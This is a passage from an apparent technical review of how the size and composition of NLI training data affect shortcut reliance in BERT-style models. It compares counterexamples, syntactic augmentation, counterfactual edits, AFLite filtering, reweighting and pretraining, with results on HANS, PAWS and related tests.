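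The rise from 53.8% to 62.5% could therefore be partly due to other differences between the two studies. The curves that Tu and colleagues recorded during training are better evidence because they compare the same models after different numbers of passes. Bandel and colleagues' results for one and six passes show a similar pattern, especially for the smaller RoBERTa.

### Extra training on the difficult examples

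If the late improvement comes from counterexamples, additional training on data rich in them should produce it sooner. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three passes over all of MultiNLI, then for three more over only the forgettable examples. These were 63,390 pairs that a much simpler model, which ignores word order, failed to learn or retain.

Selecting forgettable examples reverses the usual association between overlap and labels, and it doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut beforehand. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In the full dataset, the average was 0.33 for entailed pairs and 0.22 for the others. Among the forgettable examples, it was 0.26 for entailed pairs and 0.30 for the others.

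| Training | MultiNLI matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset only | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Full dataset, then 63,390 random examples | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Full dataset, then 63,390 forgettable examples | 83.1% | 70.5% |

The random control shows that the extra updates alone cannot explain the gain. This result is consistent with the benefit of longer training, because the extra updates were only three passes through 63,390 examples, or about half a pass through MultiNLI, at a fifth of the original learning rate.

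Part of the gain may come from a change in how readily the model answers "entailment". Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT could already distinguish many entailed HANS pairs from non-entailed ones, but only with a very high probability threshold for entailment. After the extra training, the usual threshold of 50% worked best. The model may therefore have learned less about grammar from the counterexamples than the increase of nearly eight points suggests, and more about how confident to be when two sentences share many words.

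What models learn about non-entailment also seems easy to disrupt. Bhargava and colleagues took training examples on which BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence, then misspelled 30% of the content words. This reduces exact word matches, so a model that relied only on overlap should have answered "entailment" less often. But when the misspellings were letter substitutions, BERT's accuracy rose by 35.5 points on entailed pairs and fell by 23.9 on contradictions. RoBERTa's rose by 20.4 and fell by 17.6. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the errors may have obscured the subtle signs of non-entailment, which the models had learned from few examples, so the models relied on the overlap that remained.

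### Patterns that need more examples

Counterexamples helped more with some kinds of HANS pairs than others. The smaller BERT model scored 75.8% on lexical overlap pairs, 59.1% on constituent pairs and 52.7% on subsequence pairs. Tu and colleagues note that 85% of the 727 counterexamples are lexical overlap pairs, which leaves about 109 for the other two types. The scores fit this distribution, but some subsequence pairs may also be harder. In an experiment cited by McCoy and colleagues, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin.

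A larger difference appears in paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Tu and colleagues trained models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which contains 364,000 pairs of questions. In QQP, pairs made of the same words are nearly always paraphrases. They tested the models on PAWS, a challenge set that includes pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

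QQP has 247 counterexamples in which both questions contain the same words but differ in meaning. Pretraining did not consistently improve scores on PAWS. The model trained from scratch scored 40.6%, and the four pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%.

To find out whether PAWS requires more examples than HANS, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on each challenge set, using 11,990 examples from each for training and the rest for testing. All the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but their accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and reached only about 90% with all the training examples.

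PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than HANS sentences, with an average of 20.7 words compared with 9.2, and parse trees 11.4 levels deep compared with 7.5. BERT and RoBERTa were less accurate on PAWS examples with longer sentences or deeper parse trees. A few hundred counterexamples may therefore be enough to overcome one shortcut but not another.

The HANS curve probably understates how many ordinary counterexamples a model needs. The training and test examples in that experiment come from the same 30 templates, so a model can get every test pair right by learning the templates. MultiNLI's counterexamples are much more varied and, as the Enron example shows, often involve more than a change in word order.

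Counterexamples to one shortcut may also do little to correct another. The extra training on forgettable examples raised accuracy on HANS but not on the hard subset of matched MultiNLI, where clues in the hypothesis are misleading. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then selected new forgettable examples with a model that received only the hypothesis. Training on these raised accuracy on the hard subset from 76.5% to 78.0%.

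### Training on several datasets at once

Collecting more counterexamples usually requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Tu and colleagues therefore tested *multi-task learning*, in which a model trains on several datasets together, with a shared pretrained network and a separate output layer for each dataset. For NLI, they combined MultiNLI with 549,000 pairs from SNLI, 364,000 from QQP and 60,000 from PAWS. For paraphrases, they combined QQP with MultiNLI, SNLI and HANS.

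| Model | Training | MultiNLI matched | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | One dataset | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT, smaller | Several datasets | 83.7% | 68.2% | 91.3% | 45.9% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | One dataset | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | Several datasets | 86.4% | 72.8% | 91.7% | 51.7% |

Multi-task learning improved PAWS accuracy for both BERT and RoBERTa, but it improved HANS accuracy only for BERT. The larger RoBERTa model also did not benefit on HANS, scoring 75.7% with multi-task learning and 77.1% without it. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may already generalise well enough from the counterexamples in MultiNLI.

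BERT's gain on HANS is less certain than Tu and colleagues imply. They report it as significant at the 0.001 level, but give the standard deviation of the single-dataset score as 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another. If 3.4 is correct, the p-value would be between 0.01 and 0.02.

The gain also did not depend simply on the amount of NLI data. SNLI is larger than MultiNLI and covers the same task, but leaving it out lowered HANS accuracy by only 1.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Leaving out QQP lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, and leaving out PAWS lowered it by 3.6. Standard deviations were as high as 3.7 points, so these results do not reliably rank the datasets, but adding SNLI more than doubled the number of NLI examples and had at most a small effect.

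In a second removal experiment, Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples from QQP, less than 0.1% of the dataset. PAWS accuracy with multi-task learning fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to the 36.1% reached without the additional datasets. Removing 228 random QQP pairs lowered it only to 44.3%, as did removing the 727 counterexamples from MultiNLI. The additional datasets had apparently improved accuracy on PAWS by helping BERT learn from the counterexamples in QQP, and the counterexamples in MultiNLI could not replace them.

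### Changing the size and keeping the composition

These removal experiments are strong evidence that pretrained models learn from counterexamples, but they hardly change the size of the training set. They also reduce both the number and the proportion of counterexamples. When all non-entailed pairs with high overlap are gone, the shortcut gives the correct label for every remaining high-overlap pair. A model that responded only to the proportion of counterexamples would therefore also do worse on HANS after the removal, but it would gain nothing from a larger dataset with the same composition.

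Random samples of different sizes separate the two, because on average they contain the same proportion of counterexamples. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on three such samples as controls for another experiment. The expected numbers of counterexamples in the table follow from the count of 727:

| Training pairs | Expected full-overlap counterexamples | MultiNLI matched | HANS |
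|---|---|---|---|
| 17,748 | 33 | 74.7% | 50.8% |
| 46,740 | 87 | 78.8% | 51.3% |
| 63,390 | 117 | 79.9% | 51.8% |
| 392,703 | 727 | 84.5% | 63.1% |

This is more direct evidence that quantity matters. Training on the full dataset produced a HANS score about 11 points higher than training on the largest sample, though the shortcut was about equally reliable in both. The benefit of more data was uneven, however. Between 17,748 and 63,390 pairs, MultiNLI accuracy rose by five points and HANS accuracy by only one. The larger HANS gain must occur between 63,390 pairs and the full dataset, a range that the study did not test.

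If BERT made the same number of passes over each training set, it also received about six times as many updates on the full dataset as on the largest sample. Since longer training improves HANS accuracy by itself, some of the difference may come from the extra updates. A fair test would use proportionally more passes for the smaller samples. The overall scores also don't show whether the gain came from better discrimination or from answering "entailment" less often.

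More counterexamples are not enough by themselves. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-medium, which has 42 million parameters, on all of MultiNLI. It scored 79.6% on MultiNLI and 51.0% on HANS, almost the same as the 110-million-parameter model trained on 63,390 pairs, even though BERT-medium was trained on about six times as many counterexamples.

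## The view that composition matters more than size

Training on more of MultiNLI can raise accuracy on HANS, but researchers have also obtained large gains by changing only a small part of the training set. They added a few hundred or a few thousand chosen examples, edited existing ones, removed the most predictable ones, or gave some examples more influence. The gain should carry over to sentences unlike the new examples if the model has learned the relation between premise and hypothesis, but not if it has only learned the pattern of the new examples.

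### Adding examples built like the challenge set

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs to MultiNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. The new pairs used the same 30 sentence patterns as HANS but none of its examples. After training on the combined data, BERT and ESIM labeled nearly every HANS pair correctly. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI rose only slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

Better examples are of limited use to a model that cannot represent the distinction they illustrate. Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, gained less and reached only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. Its MultiNLI accuracy also fell, from 72.4% to 66.0%.

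BERT could have reached 100% by memorising the 30 patterns. McCoy and colleagues tested this with five further experiments, each of which left six patterns out of the added data and then tested the model on those six. The table gives some of BERT's scores on patterns it had not trained on:

| Pattern left out of training | Correct label | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and the other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
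| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | non-entailment | 25% | 97% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | non-entailment | 50% | 100% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | entailment | 100% | 3% |
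| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | entailment | 100% | 0% |

The first two rows suggest that BERT learned something general about subjects and objects. The next two rows come from a single experiment that left out both patterns. BERT answered "non-entailment" for nearly all of these pairs, so its 100% on the sentences with "unless" does not show that it learned what "unless" means.

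The results on passive sentences are the clearest sign of template learning. In one experiment, the added data contained only entailed passives, and BERT labeled all the non-entailed ones as entailed. In another, the added data contained only non-entailed passives, and BERT labeled all the entailed ones as non-entailed. It had apparently learned to give every passive premise whichever label the added passives had.

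Averaged over all the patterns left out of training, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs was 56%, compared with 12% after training on MultiNLI alone. Accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 97% to 73%. Overall accuracy therefore rose from 55% to 64%, still far below the 100% that BERT reached when it trained on every pattern.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another research group's comparison sentences, a type that HANS does not include. In each pair, the premise describes one thing as, for example, more or less nasty than another, and the hypothesis swaps the two. With the full set of added patterns, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on entailed pairs stayed at 100%, so BERT was not simply answering "entailment" less often. Most HANS sentences are short, and the benefit seems to have been largely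 limited to sentences of similar length.

### Rearranging sentences from MultiNLI

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* tests whether far fewer examples, less similar to HANS, can have a comparable effect. It considers two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. BERT may not represent the necessary grammatical information, in which case it would need many examples of every construction. Or it may represent this information but not use it for NLI, because MultiNLI contains so few examples in which grammar decides the label. In that case, a few examples of one construction should be enough to improve BERT's performance on others too.

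The researchers took hypotheses from MultiNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and swapped the subject and object to get "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They used the original as the premise and the swapped version as the hypothesis, and labeled the pair neutral. Some of these labels are doubtful. If the buyer met the seller, for instance, the seller presumably met the buyer.

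They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MultiNLI and trained BERT 15 times on each version. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. The HANS scores are averages:

| HANS pairs | Correct label | MultiNLI only | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | non-entailment | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other lexical overlap | non-entailment | 30% | 44% | 64% | 66% |
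| Other lexical overlap | entailment | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| Subsequence | non-entailment | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Subsequence | entailment | 99% | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Constituent | non-entailment | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Constituent | entailment | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

Adding 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the size of MultiNLI, raised overall HANS accuracy from 57% to 63%. In Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' comparison of random samples, adding about 329,000 pairs raised HANS accuracy by 11 points. The two studies trained BERT differently, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but the difference in the number of added pairs is very large.

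The gain extended beyond the construction in the added data. On sentences with relative clauses, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" paired with "The banker called the tourists", accuracy rose from 33% to 83% with the largest set, so BERT must already have had some usable knowledge of relative clauses. But accuracy on non-entailed passives rose only from 1% to 13%, and the researchers suggest that pretraining may not have taught BERT enough about passives.

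BERT improved partly because it predicted "entailment" less often. On lexical overlap pairs other than swaps, the average of the entailed and non-entailed scores rose from 63% to about 71%, much less than the non-entailed score alone. On subsequence pairs, the average rose only from 52% to about 54%, so BERT was hardly better at distinguishing entailed pairs from non-entailed ones.

The type of added example mattered more than the number. Tripling the added data from 405 to 1,215 pairs barely improved accuracy. Different sets of 1,215 pairs had different effects, with accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs ranging from 29% with correctly labelled passive sentences to 73% with swapped subjects and objects. Randomly shuffled words with random labels gave 35%, not significantly better than the 28% without added data.

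### Teaching with simple sentences

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple but Challenging*, applied a similar remedy to short sentences that a reader might expect to be easy. Their test set, Simple Pair, uses templates to generate premises and hypotheses such as "The apple is expensive" and "The professor saw the dog". The intended label is always neutral. They fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later encoder, on either SNLI or MultiNLI. None of the models scored above 35.4% on any part of the test.

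The models made two main kinds of error. All of them tended to predict that "The apple is expensive" contradicts "The banana is expensive". BERT and RoBERTa also tended to predict that "The apple is expensive and the orange is sweet" entails "The apple is sweet", as if any subject in the premise could go with any adjective in it.

In the error about the apple and the orange, the models clearly fail to connect subjects with what the sentence says about them. The other error may partly reflect SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene, which often makes sentences with different subjects contradictory. Luo and colleagues found evidence for this by changing the hypothesis to "The apple is expensive and the orange is juicy". The models recognised the neutral label much more often once the hypothesis also mentioned the event in the premise.

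The researchers then added 6,000 pairs of the same type to each training set, about 1.5% of the size of MultiNLI or 1% of SNLI. These pairs differed from the test pairs and were split equally among the three labels. Accuracy on Simple Pair rose to nearly 100%, while accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI remained high.

To check whether the models had only learned the templates, Luo and colleagues built a test from real SNLI and MultiNLI sentences. One part pairs premises with randomly chosen hypotheses, so the two sentences are usually unrelated. Most models improved on this part, but three of the twelve got worse. Another part joins two unrelated sentences with "and" and swaps their subjects in the hypothesis. Without the added data, every model was wrong on more than 85% of these pairs. Adding it raised accuracy by up to 56.9 percentage points for models trained on MultiNLI and 47.7 for those trained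 on SNLI.

This is good evidence that the models learned more than the templates. But the intended label in the new test is again always neutral, so a model could improve on both tests just by answering "neutral" more often. The models cannot have done this indiscriminately, because their accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI would have fallen, but labeling loosely related sentences neutral more often could explain some of the gain.

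### Editing examples to change their labels

Someone has to find a weakness before adding examples that address it. *Counterfactual data* are meant to avoid this. A crowd worker takes an existing example and changes as little as possible to make a different label correct. For instance, a premise about two children eating a pizza entails "The two children near the lady are eating something". Replacing "eating" with "drinking" produces a contradiction. All the other words now occur with both labels, so a model should learn that they don't determine the label.

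Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this with 8,300 examples, of which about 1,700 were original SNLI pairs and the rest were edited versions of them. To separate the effect of the edits from that of size, they compared three training sets: the 8,300 examples, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. They fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa 20 times in each round of training and tested it on MultiNLI.

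Huang and colleagues got better results from the counterfactual data than from the 1,700 original pairs, but no better than from an ordinary dataset as large as the counterfactual one. If editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new hypothesis, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits.

The variety of language in each set may explain the result. The ordinary pairs contained 60,200 different four-word sequences, compared with 42,500 in the counterfactual set and 21,500 in the originals. An edited example repeats most of its source, so it adds less variety than a new one.

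Training on counterfactual data made the model less robust on one test, which adds "and false is not true" to MultiNLI hypotheses. The phrase introduces a negation but leaves the correct label unchanged. The model trained on the originals plus nearly 6,600 counterfactual edits scored lower than either of the others. Huang and colleagues also tried HANS-like adversarial examples, but all their models scored below 3%, too low for a useful comparison.

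Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, measured how the benefit of counterfactual data depends on training-set size. They trained RoBERTa on increasing amounts of counterfactual data and on equal amounts of ordinary SNLI data, again testing on MultiNLI. Below about 2,000 examples, the counterfactual data gave better results. Beyond that, accuracy with counterfactual data levelled off, while accuracy with ordinary data kept rising and overtook it.

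#### Why narrow edits have limited benefits

Joshi and He explain this with a simplified linear model. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two groups of numerical features. The robust features *x*ᵣ have the same relation to the label in all data, while the relation of the spurious features *x*ₛ to the label can change. In the training data, the averages of the two groups for a given label are *y*μᵣ and *y*μₛ, so a model has no way to tell them apart. An ideal edit changes the label and the robust features but nothing else:

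(*x*ᵣ, *x*ₛ, *y*) → (*x*ᵣ − 2*y*μᵣ, *x*ₛ, −*y*)

The edit changes the average of *x*ᵣ from *y*μᵣ to −*y*μᵣ, which is correct for the new label. The spurious features don't change, so in the combined data they occur equally often with both labels. Least-squares regression therefore gives them a weight of zero.

By the same reasoning, incomplete edits can cause a problem. Suppose that verbs and numbers both matter for the label, but workers change only verbs. The numbers stay the same when the label changes, as the spurious features do, so the regression gives them zero weight too. Joshi and He prove that a model trained on such data can do worse than one trained on unedited data if the edited features carry too little of the useful information.

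To see whether this happens in practice, they sorted the SNLI edits by type. *Lexical* edits replace a few words with others of the same grammatical class, *insertions* only add words, and *phrase replacements* exchange a short phrase. Each training set had 1,400 examples: 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, or, for comparison, 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show the type of edit in the test set:

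| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Number words | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Lexical edits | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

A model trained on lexical edits or insertions did best on edits of the same type and usually did worse than the ordinary model on the others. The insertion model, for example, lost about 14 points on negation. Phrase replacements transferred better, probably because that category is broad and overlaps with several others.

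Joshi and He then kept the total at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types from one to six. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose with the number of types. The levelling off in their learning curve is therefore what one would expect if workers kept making the same few kinds of edit. More of these edits repeat features the model has already learned to use, while more ordinary pairs keep adding new ones.

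The edits also strengthened some of the artefacts they were supposed to weaken. Inserting "not" is an easy way to change a label, so among hypotheses with a negation, the share of contradictions was higher in the counterfactual data than in the originals. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, the model trained on counterfactual data was 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for the model trained on ordinary data. The association between high overlap and entailment also became stronger, although both models already scored below 10% on the non-entailed half of HANS.

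### Removing predictable examples

Instead of writing new examples, researchers can remove the ones that a shortcut solves. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, investigated a method called AFLite that does this without a list of known shortcuts:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random 10% of SNLI, use it to convert every other pair into a vector, and set the 10% aside.
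2. Split the remaining data at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on the vectors in one part and let it predict the labels in the other.
3. Give each pair a *predictability score*, the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the pairs with the highest scores, provided that they exceed a threshold, and repeat the process on the rest.

The process stops when too few pairs exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size. AFLite reduced SNLI from about 550,000 training pairs to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues compared the larger RoBERTa model trained on these with one trained on all of SNLI and one trained on 182,000 random pairs. The scores are for the non-entailed pairs in HANS, averaged over five runs:

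| Training data | Pairs | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 550,000 | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random sample | 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| AFLite selection | 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on a random third of SNLI instead of the whole dataset lowered accuracy on all three kinds of pair, even though the mix of examples was about the same. This supports the view that more data helps. But training on the selected third gave better results than training on the full dataset, so in this experiment the choice of examples mattered more than a threefold difference in size.

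Some of the averages are uncertain. The standard deviation was 14.7 points for the random sample on lexical overlap and 15.2 points for the AFLite selection on constituent pairs. The table also omits the entailed pairs, so some of the gain could come from answering "entailment" less often.

On other tests, the gains were smaller and less consistent. In a diagnostic set of hand-written examples, training on the selection instead of the full dataset raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.7% on examples that test logic, but lowered it from 72.6% to 69.9% on those that test who did what to whom. On questions that require world knowledge, the random sample gave the highest accuracy, at 56.4%, followed by the selection at 53.9% and the full dataset at 51.8%.

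Le Bras and colleagues also used the filtered data as a harder benchmark. Model accuracy fell from 92% on the original SNLI to 62% on the filtered version, while human accuracy stayed high. Part of the usual SNLI score therefore depends on examples that a linear classifier can solve from RoBERTa's vectors.

In *How Hard is this Test Set?* (2024), Cosma and colleagues trained on 33% of the SNLI training data and matched the test performance of training on all of it. This suggests that many SNLI pairs are redundant for ordinary accuracy. It does not by itself show that the model relies less on shortcuts, since a model can use them to do well on the SNLI test.

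#### Replacing what the filter removes

Filtering leaves less data, which can reduce accuracy. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), Wu, Gardner and colleagues tried to avoid this by generating new examples and keeping only those that did not strengthen known artefacts.

They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to generate a premise, a label and a hypothesis. To reduce labelling errors, they trained it to give a hypothesis a lower probability when the label was wrong, and they discarded pairs if a separate RoBERTa model gave their label a low probability.

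The next step uses the z-statistic described earlier, which measures how much a feature's distribution over the labels differs from an even one. The features are single words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, word overlap, and the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT model. The filter processes the candidates in batches. Before each batch, it finds the features with the highest z-statistics for each label in the data accepted so far. It then rejects any new candidate that has one of these features and the corresponding label. For example, it would reject a new contradiction containing "nobody" if that word was already strongly associated with contradiction, but it could keep a new entailment containing the same word.

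GPT-2 had learned SNLI's artefacts so well that this filter would have removed about 85% of its output. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it further to avoid the words that caused rejections. They then combined old and new pairs in several ways and fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on each:

| Training data | Pairs | SNLI | SNLI, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,367 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
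| Original SNLI and filtered new pairs | 1,142,475 | 90.7% | 81.8% |
| Filtered SNLI and filtered new pairs | 933,085 | 88.1% | 82.8% |

Doubling the dataset with filtered pairs improved accuracy on the hard subset by about 1.4 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. Filtering the original pairs as well made the dataset smaller but raised the gain to about 2.5 points. This again favours composition over size, although the gain is modest and ordinary accuracy fell by more than two points. The hard subset is a favourable test for this method because both the filter and the subset depend on a hypothesis-only model's predictions. On HANS, which tests a different shortcut, the best improvement was 13.3 points.

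#### Objections to filtering

One objection to filtering is that it also removes useful examples, as the loss of ordinary accuracy suggests. A pair can be easy to predict because it contains an artefact or because it is a clear and typical case of entailment. AFLite does not distinguish between the two, since it scores pairs only by how often the linear classifiers labelled them correctly. A filter based on z-statistics has a related problem with words such as "not", whose link with contradiction is only partly an artefact.

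Filtering also cannot guarantee that no bias remains. *Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) therefore proposes amplifying the biases in the training data instead, and testing models on examples where those biases are misleading. A model that does well in this setup must have overcome the bias itself, whereas a model trained on filtered data may do well only because it had less bias to learn. The proposal is a stricter way to test models, not a way to improve training data, so it does not contradict the finding that filtering can raise accuracy on HANS.

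### Changing weights instead of data

Reweighting changes the effective composition of a training set without adding or removing examples. Weighted training, which Utama and colleagues used with their detector, minimises Σ *wᵢ* ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight. An example with a weight of 10 counts as much as ten copies. If the 727 full-overlap counterexamples that Tu and colleagues found in MultiNLI each had a weight of 10, their share of the total would rise from 0.2% to 1.8%. Product of experts has a similar effect. During training, it combines the main model's probabilities *p* with a biased model's probabilities *b* as softmax(log *p* + log *b*). If the biased model already gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the combined prediction is good even when the main model is undecided, so the example has little influence on the main model. *Syntactic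 Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* lists HANS accuracies of 66% to 74% for BERT with methods that use a biased model or emphasise difficult examples, compared with at most 65% for its own added sentences. But reweighting depends on the counterexamples already in the data and adds no variety to them.

### Counterfactuals written by a language model

Language models have made counterfactual examples easier to produce and target. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) combined them with a training schedule designed to preserve ordinary accuracy. The model was ELECTRA-Small, a compact encoder that scored 89.4% on SNLI when given both sentences and 61.6% when given only the hypothesis.

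The method starts by finding pairs of adjacent words that give away a label. It ranks each pair *w* for each label *l* by

log(count(*w*, *l*)) × log( *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) ).

The count raises the scores of common word pairs, and taking its logarithm keeps very common ones from dominating the list. "Nobody is" occurred 1,784 times, always with contradiction, so its score is about 8.2. "In the" occurred 33,127 times with contradiction, but that was only 42% of its occurrences, so its score is about 2.4. A similar measure without the logarithm of the count had ranked "in the" first.

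Román Jaimes selected SNLI examples that contained the highest-ranked word pairs and had the language model GPT-5-mini change their labels by rewriting the premises, with the hypotheses unchanged. Entailments became contradictions, contradictions became entailments, and neutral examples were split evenly between the two. In one entailment example, two boys jump on a trampoline and the hypothesis is "The boys are outside". Adding "inside" to the premise makes the example a contradiction. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each rewritten example, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both approved.

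Each hypothesis now occurs with two different labels, so the hypothesis alone no longer helps to predict either. In the earlier crowd-written edits, by contrast, workers could change the hypothesis and introduce new artefacts by inserting words such as "not".

The final training data consisted of 14,631 original examples, their 14,631 counterfactuals and 29,262 random SNLI pairs. Román Jaimes drew new random pairs for each of three passes (*dynamic balanced sampling*), so ordinary examples made up half of each pass. Training started from the model already fine-tuned on SNLI and used a low learning rate. The comparison method, here called direct fine-tuning, left out the random pairs.

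The test set contained 468 pairs, each with an original SNLI example and its counterfactual. *Consistency* is the share of pairs in which the model labelled both versions correctly, so a hypothesis-only model must score zero.

| Training | SNLI | Test set with counterfactuals | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Dynamic balanced sampling | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

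The improvement in consistency is much larger than chance would produce among 468 cases, and the random SNLI pairs preserved most of the original accuracy. Román Jaimes attributes the loss of accuracy under direct fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting. A change in label proportions may also have contributed. None of the counterfactuals is neutral, so neutral examples make up only a sixth of the data for direct fine-tuning, compared with a third of SNLI. The random pairs raise the neutral share to a quarter, which would make the model less likely to stop predicting neutral.

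The test does not show how widely the improvement applies. GPT-5-mini wrote the training and test counterfactuals with the same instructions, and both sets target highly ranked word pairs. The model may therefore have learned some patterns in GPT-5-mini's edits along with the relation between the sentences. The study used one small encoder and did not test it on HANS or MultiNLI.

It did vary the amount of selected data, from none to about 29,000 examples including the originals. Consistency rose quickly at first, then more slowly, and levelled off at about 81%. As with the swapped subjects and objects, the first additions produced most of the benefit.

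## The view that the pretrained model matters more than the amount of task data

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on the same MultiNLI pairs, and the models scored between 62.5% and 77.1% on HANS. The labelled data were identical, so the differences must come mainly from the models. However, the four models rank in the same order on MultiNLI, so HANS scores alone are not enough to determine which has the highest effective robustness.

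### Models compared at equal accuracy

Liu and colleagues compared effective robustness by fine-tuning models on samples of MultiNLI or SNLI, then testing them on the other dataset, on HANS, and on MedNLI, a set of clinical sentence pairs. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for every model and sample size, because the best settings can depend on the amount of data.

They call one model more *sample-efficient* than another if it reaches the same in-distribution accuracy with fewer labelled examples. A more sample-efficient model is not necessarily more robust. In the earlier invented example, model A is more sample-efficient, but model B has higher effective robustness.

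Liu and colleagues changed one property at a time. The table gives their results for NLI, averaged over the out-of-distribution tests:

| Change | Labelled examples needed | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning BERT with a prompt instead of a new output layer | Fewer, but only in small samples | Higher, but only in small samples |
| Using a larger BERT model | Fewer | About the same |
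| Pretraining RoBERTa on more text | Fewer | Higher |

The benefit of prompts shrank as the training set grew, and had disappeared by about 1,000 examples. It also depended on the test set. When the researchers trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on SNLI, prompts reduced the number of examples needed but did not improve robustness.

Zero-shot BERT was no more robust than one would expect from its in-distribution accuracy. Its out-of-distribution accuracy was on or below the line that the prompt-based models formed as their training samples grew. If labelled examples were the main source of a model's weaknesses, zero-shot BERT should have been above that line, because it was given none.

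The BERT models came in five sizes, from 2 layers to 24, and the RoBERTa models had been pretrained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens. More pretraining text was the only change that improved average robustness over the whole range of sample sizes.

### Why larger models still score higher on HANS

The finding that larger BERT models are no more robust may be compatible with their higher HANS scores, because effective robustness compares models at equal in-distribution accuracy. Tu and colleagues found that the larger BERT model scored almost nine points higher on HANS than the smaller one, but they trained both on all of MultiNLI, and the larger model also had higher in-distribution accuracy. To match the smaller model's accuracy, the larger one would have to train on fewer examples, which would probably lower its HANS score too. A larger model can therefore be the better choice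 for a given dataset even if its effective robustness is no higher.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' comparison of random samples gives a rough idea of how much of the HANS gain this could explain. When the training set grew from 63,390 pairs to all of MultiNLI, the smaller BERT model gained about 2.5 HANS points for each MultiNLI point. At this rate, the larger BERT model's 1.7-point lead on MultiNLI would correspond to about four points on HANS. The actual difference was almost nine. The rate may be higher near the top of the range, since it was close to zero for small samples, but some of the gain could also be an effect of model size on this particular shortcut.

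Such an effect could easily go unnoticed in Liu and colleagues' average, because HANS is one of three out-of-distribution tests for each training set. Five extra points on HANS would raise the average by less than two points. Their largest BERT model also has only 340 million parameters, so the result may not hold for models many times larger.

### Fine-tuning and in-context learning

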